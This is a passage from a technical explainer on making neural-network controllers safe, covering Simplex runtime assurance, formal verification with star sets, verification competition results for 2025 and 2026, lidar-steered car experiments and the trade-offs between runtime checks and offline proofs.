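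The conventional algorithm is useful because engineers can derive when it must succeed. It is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if

y ≥ kx + b

where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm's settings. Suppose, for illustration, that k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 metres. The algorithm then detects everything at least half a metre high within 30 metres. If the car brakes at 5 metres per second squared and may need half a second to react, it can stop within 30 metres from any speed up to 15 metres per second. Below that speed, the safety layer can always stop in time for a stationary obstacle of that size.

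The safety layer checks only whether an obstacle exists. The learned system identifies objects, finds the lanes and plans the route. If the learned system misses an obstacle that the safety layer classifies as dangerous, the safety layer brings the car to a full stop. Because it has no information about lanes, it can also stop the car for a vehicle parked safely in the next lane.

### Using a network's output inside the safeguard

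Synergistic Simplex reduces these needless stops with two links between the learned system and the safety layer. Through the first, when a plan fails the check, the safety layer sends the obstacle's location to the learned system, which may then produce a new plan. The car follows the new plan only if it passes the same check, and brakes otherwise. This link therefore adds no risk as long as the new plan arrives in time.

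The second link passes the network's estimate of the lane boundaries to the safety layer. The car then brakes for an obstacle in its own lane, releases the throttle without braking for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything farther away. This link is more controversial than the first because safety standards normally forbid a verified component from relying on an unverified one.

Bansal and colleagues draw the software as a graph in which arrows show how errors can spread from one function to another. Under the rule they derive, the safety layer may use a function's output only if no chain of arrows leads in either direction between that function and the learned obstacle detector. For example, the safety layer may not use the output of an earlier processing step that feeds the detector, because one error there could disable both the detector and its safeguard.

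Under this rule, the original guarantee survives. If obstacle detection is the only faulty function, the car still avoids the collision. If lane detection fails too, neither design offers a guarantee, but the risks differ. Let f₁ be the probability that the lane error alone makes the car unsafe, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does so if nothing catches it, and f₃ the probability that the lane error misleads the safety layer. The probability of an unsafe outcome is then:

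- f₁ with Perception Simplex
- f₁ + f₂f₃(1 − f₁) with Synergistic Simplex
- f₁ + f₂(1 − f₁) with no safety layer

If f₁ is 0.1, f₂ is 0.5 and f₃ is 0.2, these come to 0.10, 0.19 and 0.55. Bansal and colleagues accept the increase because a car that misjudges its lane is already in danger, for example of drifting into oncoming traffic. But some accidents would be new, because if the network places a lane boundary a metre too far over and also misses a stopped lorry, Perception Simplex would brake, while Synergistic Simplex might only release the throttle.

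How often both faults occur together therefore matters a great deal. In the experiments, a single network estimated the lanes and detected the obstacles from the same camera and lidar data. This satisfies the rule because neither output feeds the other. But the rule covers only how errors spread through the software. It does not make the two faults statistically independent, and glare or an unfamiliar road surface could corrupt both outputs at once.

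The team tested the lane link in a driving simulator. They created missed detections by replaying the commands the network had given on an empty road. They ran each combination ten times.

| System | Obstacle in the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle near the car's lane: collisions | Obstacle near the car's lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
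| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex | 0 of 10 | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

Lane information prevented most of the needless stops. When the obstacle was in the car's own lane, both safeguards still stopped the car, which ended the run. The network in this simulator could not accept requests for a new plan, so the team tested the first link separately, with a different planner in a different simulator. There the car got past the obstacle and finished its route in 29 of 39 runs. Nobody has yet tested the two links together.

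All the tests assumed working sensors, correct lane estimates and stationary obstacles. The guarantee also covers obstacles moving away from the car, since they only leave it more room to stop, but not a pedestrian who steps into the road or another car that crosses at a junction.

### Both sides on one chip

A safety layer also needs protection from the software it guards. Bak's 2009 design put the safety layer on a separate chip. In *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety* (2025), Giorgio Buttazzo's group at the Scuola Superiore Sant'Anna in Pisa used a hypervisor to run the safety layer and the software it guards on a single chip, each with its own processor cores and memory. The hypervisor divides up the cache and the memory bandwidth, which limits the interference between cores that Bak's dissertation identified as a threat to timing.

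In the first of two case studies, a neural network running under Linux balanced a rotary inverted pendulum, a rod hinged to the end of a motor-driven arm. The fallback controller and the decision module ran under a small real-time operating system, and only that system could read the sensors or drive the motor. Every 2 milliseconds, the decision module checked the pendulum's state and whether a new command had arrived from the network, so the fallback controller could also take over if Linux was late.

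The ellipsoid calculation took at most 0.4 microseconds. In 10,000 samples, the complete exchange with the network took between 0.29 and 3.98 milliseconds, within the 4-millisecond control period. A late command would reduce performance but not safety, since the safe side does not have to wait for it.

When somebody pushed the pendulum hard enough to drive it towards instability, the fallback controller brought it back and the network resumed control. The implementation tested only the current state and left out the theory's prediction of where the network's command would lead, so a bad command could in principle have taken the pendulum out of the recoverable region between checks. The group acknowledges this and explains that time and computing power were limited, the ellipsoid was conservative, and the problem never occurred in their experiments.

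The second case study was a rover that had to drive down a corridor with obstacles, using a lidar and a camera. Its surroundings are hard to describe with equations, so the group replaced the ellipsoid with safety zones around the rover. The safe side reads the lidar directly and reduces its measurements to three distances, which the decision module compares with the zones. The camera belongs to the network's side, so a misread image cannot affect this check. But the rover's safe side also runs a stripped-down Linux, because the group needed its drivers and robotics software. The fallback controller therefore lacks the real-time operating system that protected the pendulum's.

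## Proving a neural controller safe before deployment, 2017 to 2026

The safeguards described so far are designed for a neural network that may give a dangerous command at any moment. Since about 2017, researchers have also built verifiers, programs that try to prove before deployment that a network will never give one. Stanley Bak and Taylor Johnson, who worked together on the 2014 reachability method, each lead a group that develops a verifier. Bak's group, now at Stony Brook University, develops nnenum, and Johnson's group at Vanderbilt University develops NNV.

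### A property of the network or of the whole machine

The simpler kind of proof shows that every network input in one set produces an output in another set. For the small car, an engineer might prove that the network commands at least half braking whenever the wall is less than 3 metres away. The proof needs no model of the car, because it covers only the arithmetic inside the network.

The car can still crash when this property holds, because half braking takes 4 metres to stop it from 4 metres per second. Ivanov, Carpenter and colleagues (2020) point out in *Case Study* that a safe network does not imply a safe system. More ambitious proofs therefore cover the network and the plant together, up to some horizon. This is called closed-loop verification because each command changes the plant's state, which changes the network's next input.

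The standard test for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks checks ten properties across 45 networks, in 186 combinations. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, by Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), reports that 139 of these hold. But researchers showed in 2022 that such networks are unsafe when they steer an aircraft over time.

### Star sets

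NNV and nnenum pass whole sets of inputs through the network in the form of star sets. Tumlin, Sasaki and colleagues (2026), in *NNV3*, define a star set as all the points

**x** = **c** + α₁**v**₁ + … + αₘ**v**ₘ,  where Pα ≤ q

The point **c** is the centre, and the basis vectors **v**₁ to **v**ₘ are the directions in which the set extends. The numbers α₁ to αₘ determine how far it extends in each direction. The matrix P and the vector q impose linear constraints on the α values, such as α₁ ≤ 1 or α₁ + α₂ ≥ 0. Unlike the boxes of the on-board method, a star set can tilt and have slanted sides.

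In the first of its two stages, a typical network layer computes weighted sums of its inputs and adds constants, so **x** becomes W**x** + **b**. This affine map turns a star set into another star set, which can be computed exactly. The new centre is W**c** + **b**, the new basis vectors are W**v**₁ to W**v**ₘ, and the constraints stay the same.

The layer then applies an activation function to each sum. A common choice is the rectified linear unit (ReLU), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. To handle a ReLU, the verifier finds the smallest and largest values the sum can take within the star set:

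- If the sum is never negative, the unit changes nothing.
- If the sum is never positive, the verifier sets that coordinate to zero in the centre and in every basis vector.
- If the sum can have either sign, the verifier splits the set in two. One part gets the extra constraint that the sum is at least zero, and otherwise stays the same. The other gets the constraint that the sum is at most zero, and its coordinate becomes zero.

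Finding the smallest and largest values is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

### A network with two neurons

Suppose a tiny network sets the car's acceleration. Its inputs are the distance x₁ to the wall and the speed x₂, both rescaled to run from −1 to 1. It has two ReLU units and adds their outputs:

y = ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

An engineer wants to prove that the network never commands more than 2.5 metres per second squared.

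The set of inputs is a square, represented as a star set with centre (0, 0), basis vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1), and the constraint that α₁ and α₂ both lie between −1 and 1. The affine map turns the basis vectors into (1, 1) and (1, −1), so the square becomes a diamond with corners at 2 and −2 on each axis. The smallest box around the diamond includes the point (2, 2), where both sums equal 2. No input can produce that point, because the two sums add up to 2x₁, which is at most 2.

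Both sums can have either sign, so the verifier splits the set at each unit and ends up with four star sets:

| First unit | Second unit | Acceleration | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | On | 2α₁ | 2 |
| On | Off | α₁ + α₂ | 2 |
| Off | On | α₁ − α₂ | 2 |
| Off | Off | 0 | 0 |

The largest possible acceleration is therefore exactly 2, which proves the property.

Four sets are easy to handle, but each further unit can double the number of sets. Each ACAS Xu network has 300 units, so the worst case is 2³⁰⁰ sets, or about 2 × 10⁹⁰. In practice, many units stay always on or off for a small set of inputs, and these units need no split.

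A verifier can also avoid splitting by accepting some error. Suppose the sum z entering a unit lies between a negative number l and a positive number u. The verifier adds one new variable, r, for the unit's output and requires

r ≥ 0,  r ≥ z,  r ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l)

These constraints enclose a triangle that contains every true pair of z and r, along with some false ones. In the example, l is −2 and u is 2, so each unit's output is at most z/2 + 1. Adding the two outputs gives an acceleration of at most x₁ + 2, which is at most 3. The verifier now needs only one set, but it can no longer prove the limit of 2.5. Boxes would give a bound of 4, because they allow both units to reach 2 at once.

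### Choosing between exact and approximate answers

NNV first tests sample inputs for a violation of the property. If it finds none, it computes a coarse over-approximation, then a tighter one, and uses exact splitting last. nnenum also uses several levels of approximation, but it can still settle any question about a ReLU network given enough time.

Tumlin and colleagues compared the methods on one ACAS Xu property for 20 networks, with a limit of 15 minutes each. Exact splitting proved the property for eight networks, found violations in three and ran out of time on nine. The approximate triangle method proved it for ten, found violations in three and was inconclusive on seven. It took 0.7 seconds on average, and it proved more because exact splitting often did not finish. A coarser approximation proved the property for only one network, and a commercial tool that used simple intervals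 proved it for none.

### Network verification in 2026

Bak and Johnson also help organise VNN-COMP, a yearly competition for verifiers that began in 2020. Each question consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A verifier earns 10 points for a correct proof or a valid counterexample and loses 150 for an incorrect answer. The table gives results for six of the 13 verifiers that competed in July 2026, with the share of the main track's 3,373 questions each answered.

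| Verifier | Developed at | Place | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | University of Illinois and partners | 1 | 94% |
| vibecheck | Stony Brook (Bak) | 2 | 92% |
| PyRAT | CEA-List, France | 3 | 79% |
| NNV | Vanderbilt (Johnson) | 5 | 59% |
| n2v | Vanderbilt (Johnson) | 8 | 50% |
| nnenum | Stony Brook (Bak) | 11 | 41% |

The winner passes linear upper and lower bounds through the network on a graphics processor, instead of using star sets, and splits the problem when the bounds are too loose. Bak's newer verifier, vibecheck, combines this approach with star sets and other methods. Bak and Doug Wehbe created it in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code. In 2025, before vibecheck and n2v entered, NNV came fifth and nnenum sixth of seven (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*).

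Questions about small networks have become much easier to answer. When researchers first checked the ACAS Xu properties in 2017, the proofs took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three verifiers answered all 186 questions within the limit of 116 seconds each. Some verifiers can also handle some very large networks. α,β-CROWN answered all 18 questions about an image classifier with 138 million weights, while NNV and nnenum answered none. But size is a poor guide to difficulty. On 60 questions about much smaller classifiers, many of which the organisers chose because they were hard to verify, the best verifier answered 63 per cent.

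Verifiers can also contain bugs. Ladner and colleagues count 58 incorrect answers or missing counterexamples for nnenum and 94 for NeuralSAT, the fourth-placed tool. A false proof can go unnoticed. On 200 questions about small vision transformers, a tool called ACT reported 200 proofs, while α,β-CROWN reported 123. This test could hardly expose a false proof, because its designers had removed most of the cases with counterexamples, but ACT lost points for ten answers on other tests. In the long term, the organisers want verifiers to produce proofs that another program can check. Engineers would then need to trust only the checker, as with Sha's sorting program.

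Most proofs also treat the network's arithmetic as exact, although a real computer rounds. Compressing a network to fit a small on-board processor makes the rounding errors much larger. NNV can allow for these errors by treating each weight as a range. In a test on 100 images of handwritten digits, with errors in one layer like those from 8-bit storage, NNV proved 69 classifications safe, while an earlier method proved 13.

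For networks too large for a proof, NNV offers a statistical guarantee. It tests about 9,000 sample inputs and computes a set that, with 99.9 per cent confidence, contains the network's output for at least 99.9 per cent of inputs drawn in the same way. This guarantee is weak for a controller. If 0.1 per cent of commands fell outside the set, a car that chose 20 commands a second would issue such a command about every 50 seconds.

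### Closing the loop

To verify the network and plant together, a verifier alternates between them:

1. It starts with the set of permitted starting states.
2. It passes this set through the network to find every command the network could give.
3. It computes every state the plant could reach under those commands during one control period.
4. If none of these states is unsafe, the states at the end of the period become the new starting set, and the verifier returns to step 2. It stops at the horizon.

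Each over-approximation becomes the input to the next step, so errors build up. They grow especially fast if the verifier does not record which command belongs to which state. Suppose a robot starts up to 1 metre to either side of its path, and in every control period the network moves it halfway back. After ten periods, it is within a millimetre of the path. A verifier that records only the range of positions (−1 to 1 metres) and the range of movements (−0.5 to 0.5 metres) must include the case of a robot at 1 metre that moves another half metre outwards. Its set grows by half in every period and reaches 58 metres to either side after ten.

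Star sets help because the state and the command can share the same variables α, which preserves the link between them. Exact splitting preserves this link fully, and the triangle method preserves part of it. Nonlinear plants still introduce other errors. Engineers can reduce these by dividing the starting states into small pieces and verifying each separately, though this takes more computation.

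### A racing car that steers by lidar

Ivanov and colleagues at the University of Pennsylvania tested the limits of closed-loop verification with an F1TENTH car. A neural network steered the car through corridors with right-angle turns, using only lidar. The fixed throttle limited the car to about 2.4 metres per second. The car could start anywhere in a 20-centimetre range in the middle of the corridor. The researchers wanted to prove that it would drive for seven seconds, including the first corner, without coming within 0.3 metres of a wall.

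The lidar adds a step to the loop, because the verifier has to compute what the sensor would measure from every possible position. In a corridor, if a wall is 0.75 metres away and a ray makes an angle φ with the shortest line to it, the ray travels 0.75/cos φ metres. This is 4.32 metres at 80 degrees and 4.79 metres at 81 degrees, so a one-degree uncertainty in the car's heading changes this reading by almost half a metre. Near a corner, a ray may also hit either of two walls, and the verifier has to follow each possibility separately. The number of combinations can grow exponentially with the number of rays.

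The researchers used Verisig, which converts a network into a hybrid automaton so that Flow*, the reachability program for nonlinear systems, can analyse it together with the car. All the networks had two hidden layers and were trained by reinforcement learning. The full lidar scan has 1,081 rays, but the networks received only 21, 41 or 61. Verisig first divided the starting range into pieces 0.5 centimetres wide and, if the proof failed, used smaller pieces, down to 0.1 centimetres.

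| Lidar rays | Neurons per layer | Result | Average time per piece |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 64 | 5 of 6 networks verified | 1.1 to 2.4 hours |
| 21 | 128 | 5 of 6 networks verified | 3.8 to 6.4 hours |
| 41 | 64 | 1 network verified, except for 2 of 100 pieces | 3.3 hours |
| 41 | 128 | 1 network, not verified | |
| 61 | 64 or 128 | 2 networks, neither verified | |

Verifying one of the networks for seven seconds of driving was split into 100 pieces that took an average of 4.7 hours each, or about 19 days of processor time in total. The researchers ran many pieces at once on an 80-core computer. Analysing the network took only 5 to 20 per cent of the time, and the rest went on the car and the lidar model.

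Verification also depended on how smoothly a network responded to its inputs. The researchers trained half of the 21-ray networks with the DDPG algorithm and half with TD3, a more stable successor. Verisig verified all six TD3 networks with the widest pieces, but it could not verify two of the six DDPG networks even with the narrowest. Some of the DDPG networks steered very differently after tiny changes in the starting position.

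### Verified controllers that crashed

The researchers then tested all twelve 21-ray networks on a real car, in a corridor with the same dimensions as the model. Each network made ten runs with most of the reflective surfaces covered and ten with them uncovered. According to the proofs, the ten verified networks should never have come within 0.3 metres of a wall. They avoided the walls in 90 of 100 runs with the surfaces covered, but in only 64 of 100 with them uncovered.

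The faults lay in the lidar model, which left out the effect of shiny surfaces. When a laser beam bounces off one, the sensor can report open space where there is a wall. The researchers saw similar crashes in simulation when they removed five random rays near the corner. The four networks they show were then safe in between 24 and 83 per cent of runs. They could not train a network to cope with such sensor errors using the same learning algorithms.

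Ivanov and colleagues conclude that verification was strongly correlated with safe behaviour when the surfaces were covered. But their results do not show that the verified networks drove more safely than the unverified ones, because the two unverified networks avoided the walls in 19 of 20 runs with covered surfaces. In the corridor without covers, the training algorithm made a large difference even among verified networks. Those trained with TD3 were safe in 50 of 60 runs, and those trained with DDPG in 14 of 40.

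### Closed-loop verification in 2026

A second yearly competition, ARCH-COMP, has a category for neural networks that control a plant. Four tools took part in 2026, on the same 12 problems as the year before. NNV, which had competed in earlier years, was not among them, although Johnson and others from Vanderbilt helped to write the report. Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, give these results for CORA, a tool from the Technical University of Munich:

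| Problem | Plant variables | Hidden layers | Horizon | Result and computing time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car reaching a target | 4 | 1 of 500 neurons | 10 s | Proved in 8 s |
| Quadcopter reaching and holding an altitude | 12 | 3 of 64 | 5 s | Proved in 33 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, ordinary training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 6 s | Proved in 412 s |
| Robot avoiding an obstacle, robust training | 4 | 2 of 64 | 6 s | Proved in 2 s |
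| Spacecraft docking | 4 | 2 of 256 | 40 s | Inconclusive after 95 s |

CORA also proved that a car with cruise control would keep a safe distance for five seconds after the car ahead suddenly slowed. Of 23 cases, counting variants of the same problem, CORA proved the property in 14, found a violation in seven and was inconclusive in two. The violations are also useful because they can warn engineers of problems before real-world tests. In one, a simulated aeroplane with 12 state variables broke its limits within two seconds.

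One of the 14 proofs covers less than the problem required. For a cart that balances a pole, CORA succeeded only after shrinking each of the four variables' starting range to 40 per cent of its original width, which left 2.6 per cent of the original set by volume.

The spacecraft shows how errors accumulate over a long horizon. Its network issues a new command every second, so the verifier has to analyze the control loop 40 times. Simulated flights looked stable, but the computed set of reachable states grew too large to prove anything.

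Training can make a network much easier to verify. For the robot, CORA verified the robust network, which was trained on whole sets of states instead of single ones, about 180 times faster than the ordinary network. To verify the ordinary network, CORA had to split the starting set repeatedly.

These times cannot be compared directly with the hours that Verisig took in 2020, because the ARCH-COMP networks receive the plant's state or quantities calculated from it rather than lidar scans or camera images. The networks are also small. The spacecraft's network has roughly 67,000 weights, about 1/2,000 as many as the image classifier that α,β-CROWN handled on its own. One of the four tools, immrax, also simplifies the problem by assuming that the network updates its command continuously, so its proofs do not cover a controller that holds each command for a full period.

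### Proofs without a time limit

The ellipsoid method of the 1990s gave a guarantee with no time limit, because its function V always decreases under the fallback controller. For a plant under neural control, researchers now train a neural network to serve as V or a similar function that marks out a safe region. The verifier must then show that the required conditions hold throughout the region. If the plant's equations can also be written as network layers, the verifier can check these conditions on a single large network, without following the control loop through time.

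VNN-COMP 2026 included two sets of such questions. The first had 12 questions about plants with two to six variables, and three verifiers answered them all, proving six safety functions correct and finding faults in the other six. The second had 80 questions about the stability of a quadcopter that moves in a vertical plane. α,β-CROWN and vibecheck answered all 80 and proved 68 of the properties, while NNV found nine violations but proved none of the properties. This set uses a small trained network in place of the quadcopter's equations, so the guarantee applies to the real machine only as far as that approximation is accurate.

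Bak's group has used a similar idea for a controller that steers a taxiing aircraft from camera images. A second network, the generator, produces an image from the aircraft's position and heading and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. Together, the two networks have only four inputs, so a verifier does not have to consider every possible combination of pixels. Each verification question is whether the steering command stays within a fixed margin of a simple linear formula, which a closed-loop verifier could then use in place of the network. Nine verifiers answered all 60 questions in 2026. But the proofs cover only images that the generator can produce, so if it cannot produce glare on a wet taxiway, for example, they do not show how the controller will react to it.

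## Runtime assurance and offline proof compared

An offline proof covers every situation that engineers described before deployment, while a runtime safeguard only has to handle the plant's current situation. Most practical differences follow from this.

| | Runtime assurance | Offline proof |
|---|---|---|
| What engineers must model | The plant, the fallback controller and the errors in the measured state | The plant, the network and the sensors that feed the network |
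| What the guarantee covers | Any command the network might give | This network, from the permitted starting states |
| How long it lasts | Indefinitely, if every accepted command leaves the plant recoverable | Usually some seconds, or indefinitely if engineers can prove a safety function |
| Work before deployment | Verifying the fallback controller and decision module | From seconds to weeks of processor time per network |
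| Work during operation | A check in every control period | None |
| Effect of network size | None, unless the check predicts the network's commands | Often decisive |
| After retraining | The guarantee still holds | Engineers must run the proof again |
| If the plant model is wrong | The fallback controller may take over too late | The plant may leave the proved states unnoticed |

In *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles*, Lin, Mitsch and colleagues (2022) ran an offline and an online method on the same simulated racing car, which a neural network steered. Before the drive, they used a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to show that a rule for choosing commands keeps the car able to reach its next waypoint at a permitted speed. The proof holds for any length of time, but it covers the rule and not the network, so a monitor checked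 each of the network's commands against the rule, using only simple arithmetic. A second monitor computed a reachable set in every control period, up to a fixed horizon.

The rule raised alarms even where the network was following the track well, while the reachability check raised none. The team had left wheel slip out of the model because theorem proving takes more human effort as the model becomes more detailed. As a result, some ordinary steering corrections broke the rule. In the final design, the fallback controller takes over only when the reachability check fails, and the car may break the long-term rule in the meantime. On two tracks with unfamiliar bends, the network alone ran off the road and the complete system stayed on it. But the unlimited guarantee lapses whenever the car breaks the rule, and nobody has proved that the fallback controller will always bring the car back into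 compliance.

### The case for checking during operation

A runtime check can treat the network as a black box. The check on the 2022 cars worked exactly the same way for the large camera network as for the much smaller lidar network. According to *Verifiable Foundation Models for Robot Safety* (Corsi, Kim and Fox, 2026), today's verifiers cannot handle the large pretrained models that now steer some robots using camera images and written instructions.

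The runtime check also needs to examine only a small set of states around the measured one, whereas an offline verifier has to cover every state the plant may start in or reach. *Verification of Neural Network Control Systems in Continuous Time* (2024) describes one method, which groups states into cells and uses a network verifier to find every command the network could give in each cell. Each extra state variable multiplies the number of cells, as it does with the grids in earlier Simplex designs.

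Runtime checks can also work in new surroundings. The 2020 proof for the lidar-steered car covered one shape of corridor, and a narrower corridor would need another proof. A reachability check takes the walls' positions as input, so the car can enter an unfamiliar corridor as long as it can locate the walls and its fallback controller works there. *A Study on Run Time Assurance for Complex Cyber Physical Systems* (Clark, Koutsoukos and colleagues, 2013), written for the US Air Force, lists untested system modes and unanticipated encounters between vehicles among the problems that engineers can solve only at run time.

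### What the safeguard costs

Clark and colleagues describe the aim as shifting the burden of analysis from the complex software to a runtime mechanism that is easier to prove safe. This reduces the burden, but someone still has to verify the decision module, the plant model and usually the fallback controller. Nobody had verified the fallback controller for the 2022 cars. Black-Box Simplex doesn't require a verified fallback controller, but it gives the decision module more to check.

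The checks can also take far more computing time than the network itself. Corsi, Amir and colleagues measured this for a shield in *Verification-Guided Shielding for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024). A shield is a program generated from a logical specification, and it replaces any action that violates the specification. In a simple simulated navigation task, the shield changed only 5 to 11 per cent of the actions, but computation took 31 to 40 times as long as with the network alone when the shield was called at every step. The multiple depends on how many formulas the shield enforces, which in this test was 1,000.

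Runtime assurance can also reduce performance, as it did on the real car in 2022, where the fallback controller did most of the driving. A shield's replacement action is safe, but it may not be a good way to continue the task.

### The case for proof before deployment

The same 2024 study shows why engineers might want a proof even when tests go well. The team trained more than 250 networks for each of two navigation tasks and picked the best five for each. In the simpler task, none of the five collided in 100 random trials, yet a verifier found inputs that would make each one steer into a wall. In further tests, the same networks collided in 0.21 to 0.62 per cent of trials. A network that collides in 0.33 per cent of trials has a 72 per cent chance of completing 100 trials without a collision.

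A verifier finds such a fault before the network is deployed, when engineers can retrain it without risk to anyone. A runtime safeguard can respond to the fault only when the plant is already in the dangerous situation, and safety then depends on the fallback controller. If the proof succeeds, the plant needs no fallback controller for the property in question, which is an advantage for a machine that cannot simply stop. It also needs no extra on-board computing, and there is no runtime check that could miss a deadline.

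A failed proof gives engineers no safe command to use in place of the controller's. Corsi, Amir and colleagues analysed hundreds of networks that performed almost perfectly in tests, and none was safe for every possible input. A better verifier would not help with networks like these, because the safety property it would have to prove is false.

Offline proof is also harder when a network steers by camera, because engineers need a model of every image it might receive. The taxiing-aircraft proofs used an image generator for this. Even lidar proved hard to model in the 2020 corridor tests. A safeguard does not need a camera model if it can reliably detect obstacles with its own simpler sensor.

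### When an assumption fails

In the earlier wet-floor example, the small car brakes at 2 metres per second squared instead of the 4 that the model assumes. At a speed of 4 metres per second, the one-period Simplex rule lets the network accelerate until the wall is 2.41 metres away and then brakes. The car now needs 4 metres to stop, so it hits the wall at about 2.5 metres per second. A network proved safe offline might do better if it happened to brake early. If it started braking 5 metres from the wall, it would stop in time, although the proof would no longer guarantee this. A safeguard designed to be less conservative lets the network use up nearly all the margin before overriding it, so an error in the braking model matters most at that moment.

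Smaller errors often do less harm to a runtime check than to an offline proof, because the check starts from a new measurement in every control period. If a slight slope adds 0.5 metres per second squared of acceleration, the predicted speed is wrong by only 0.025 metres per second after one period of 0.05 seconds. Over the seven seconds of an offline proof, the same slope could add 3.5 metres per second if the network did nothing to correct it. The slope also increases the braking distance at 4 metres per second from 2 metres to 2.29. The runtime check misjudges this too, but a margin of 0.3 metres would cover the difference.

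Engineers can add a monitor that compares the plant's observed motion with the model used in the proof. Lin and colleagues generated their first monitor with ModelPlex, which can also produce this kind, but they left it out and assumed an accurate model. If such a monitor detects that the proof no longer applies, the plant still needs a fallback controller to keep it safe.

### Proving the fallback and shrinking the checks

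The simplest way to combine the two methods is to use the offline proof for the fallback controller. *An Inductive Synthesis Framework for Verifiable Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes software that derives a simpler program from a trained network and proves that this program never leaves a certain set of safe states. During operation, a shield predicts the next state under the network's command. If that state is in the proved set, the network acts, and otherwise the program does. This is the one-period Simplex rule, with software finding both the fallback controller and its recoverable region.

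The fallback controller could also be a small neural network. If a verifier proved that this network brings the plant from a given region into an ellipsoid within a few seconds, a simple linear controller could then keep the plant there, much as in the 2014 method. The limits on network size would apply only to the fallback, so the main network could be any size and could change every week.

A second combination uses offline proof to decide where runtime checks are unnecessary. The method of Corsi, Amir and colleagues works as follows:

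1. A program divides the network's possible inputs into regions, and uses random samples to estimate which regions are safe.
2. A verifier tries to prove the network safe in each region that looks safe. If it finds a counterexample, it reclassifies the region as unsafe.
3. Another program merges the unsafe regions into fewer, larger ones. In the simpler task there were about 60,000 to begin with, and searching such a long list at every step would have cost much of the time saved. Merging may add some safe inputs, which only causes unnecessary checks.
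4. During operation, the shield runs only when the current input lies in one of the merged regions.

In the simpler task, the shield was active in 29 to 45 per cent of steps instead of all of them. Total computing time fell from 31 to 40 times that of the network alone to 13 to 22 times. The verifier ran once per network, before deployment, and took about two hours on a computing cluster. In the second task, in which a robot steered by its own sensors, the shield was active in 1 to 62 per cent of steps. The team skipped the verifier there to save time, so those regions are only probably safe.

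### A small network that has the last word

Corsi, Kim and Fox extended this method to robots with very large networks by splitting the controller in two. A large model interprets the camera image and the instruction, and passes a short list of numbers to a small network with two layers of 32 units. The small network also receives a few readings that matter for safety, such as 11 lidar distances, and chooses the action. Its safety rules, for example against driving forward when an obstacle is close ahead, must hold for every list of numbers the large model could send, so the proof remains valid even if the large model misreads the scene completely.

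They verified as much of the small network as they could and used a shield for the rest. The table gives the simulation results.

| Task | Inputs certified as safe | Actions overridden | Success, no shield | Success, with shield | Violations, no shield |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moving in a 2D arena | 99.4% | 0.09% | 100% | 100% | 0% |
| Indoor robot, custom model | 78.9% | 0.12% | 73.1% | 71.3% | 1.3% |
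| Indoor robot, off-the-shelf model | 91.2% | 1.13% | 80.1% | 68.2% | 2.7% |
| Four-legged robot outdoors | 82.7% | 0.74% | 89.6% | 87.2% | 1.6% |

With the shield, there were no violations in any task. But the success rate of the indoor robot with the off-the-shelf model fell by 12 percentage points, although the shield changed only about one action in 90. That is five or six overrides in a full 500-step episode, and a few badly timed ones may spoil a run. A larger share of this robot's inputs was certified than for the robot with the custom model, yet the shield overrode it nine times as often. The override rate depends on where a robot goes, which the certified share does not measure.

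A physical version of the indoor robot made 18 runs with the shield and did not collide. Without the shield, 27.8 per cent of runs ended in a collision. The robot succeeded in 61.1 per cent of runs both with and without the shield.

The guarantee is weaker than a conventional proof. It gives 99.99 per cent confidence that at most 0.5 per cent of the certified region, by volume, is unsafe, but a robot could spend more than 0.5 per cent of its time in the unsafe part. The proof also covers only the network's choice of action, not the robot's later motion. The simulated indoor robot moves about 6 centimetres per step and has no momentum in the model, so forbidding one forward step is enough to stop it. A fast car would need rules that account for its stopping distance.

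### Running the network inside the check

A third combination runs the offline verifier's method on board. The decision module passes the whole set of predicted states through the network to find every command the network could give, rather than assuming that the current command stays fixed. RusTReach used only the centre of each set, which made it faster but lost the guarantee. In *Case Study: Runtime Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled System*, Yang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) kept the whole set and measured how long the computation took.

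Researchers simulated a Turtlebot, a small wheeled robot with a top speed of 0.22 metres per second. A network with two hidden layers of 64 neurons had learned to steer it through a left turn in an empty space, and they then placed obstacles in its path. Every 0.2 seconds, the verifier POLAR-Express computed where the network would take the robot over the next ten steps. If the result overlapped an obstacle, a conventional avoidance routine steered the robot around it. The network resumed control once the verifier computed that the path it would take was clear.

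On a laptop with an Intel i7 processor, the check ran fast enough with ten steps, but with 15 it took 0.26 seconds, longer than the interval between checks. Looking further ahead also increased the time the avoidance routine was in control, from 27 per cent with ten steps to 32 per cent with 30, and lengthened the whole run from about 78 seconds to 89.

The network's inputs were only the robot's position and heading, so the verifier did not have to predict lidar readings or camera images. The researchers assumed that the avoidance routine was safe, so the check could establish that the network's next few moves were safe, but not that the robot could still be kept safe afterwards. Including the network in the computation makes the prediction more realistic, but it brings back the limit on network size and does not verify the fallback.

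### What aviation standards accept

Aircraft software is traditionally approved through design-time assurance, in which developers document how they built and tested each component to the required standard. Many learned components cannot meet these requirements. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), designated F3269-21, offers runtime assurance as an alternative or an addition to design-time assurance. The first edition, *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2017), covered only unmanned aircraft. The 2021 edition, which ASTM lists as active, is still meant mainly for them but may also apply to parts of crewed aircraft. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, a group that includes staff of the US Federal Aviation Administration, Boeing and the German Aerospace Center, explain the reasoning behind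 the revision.

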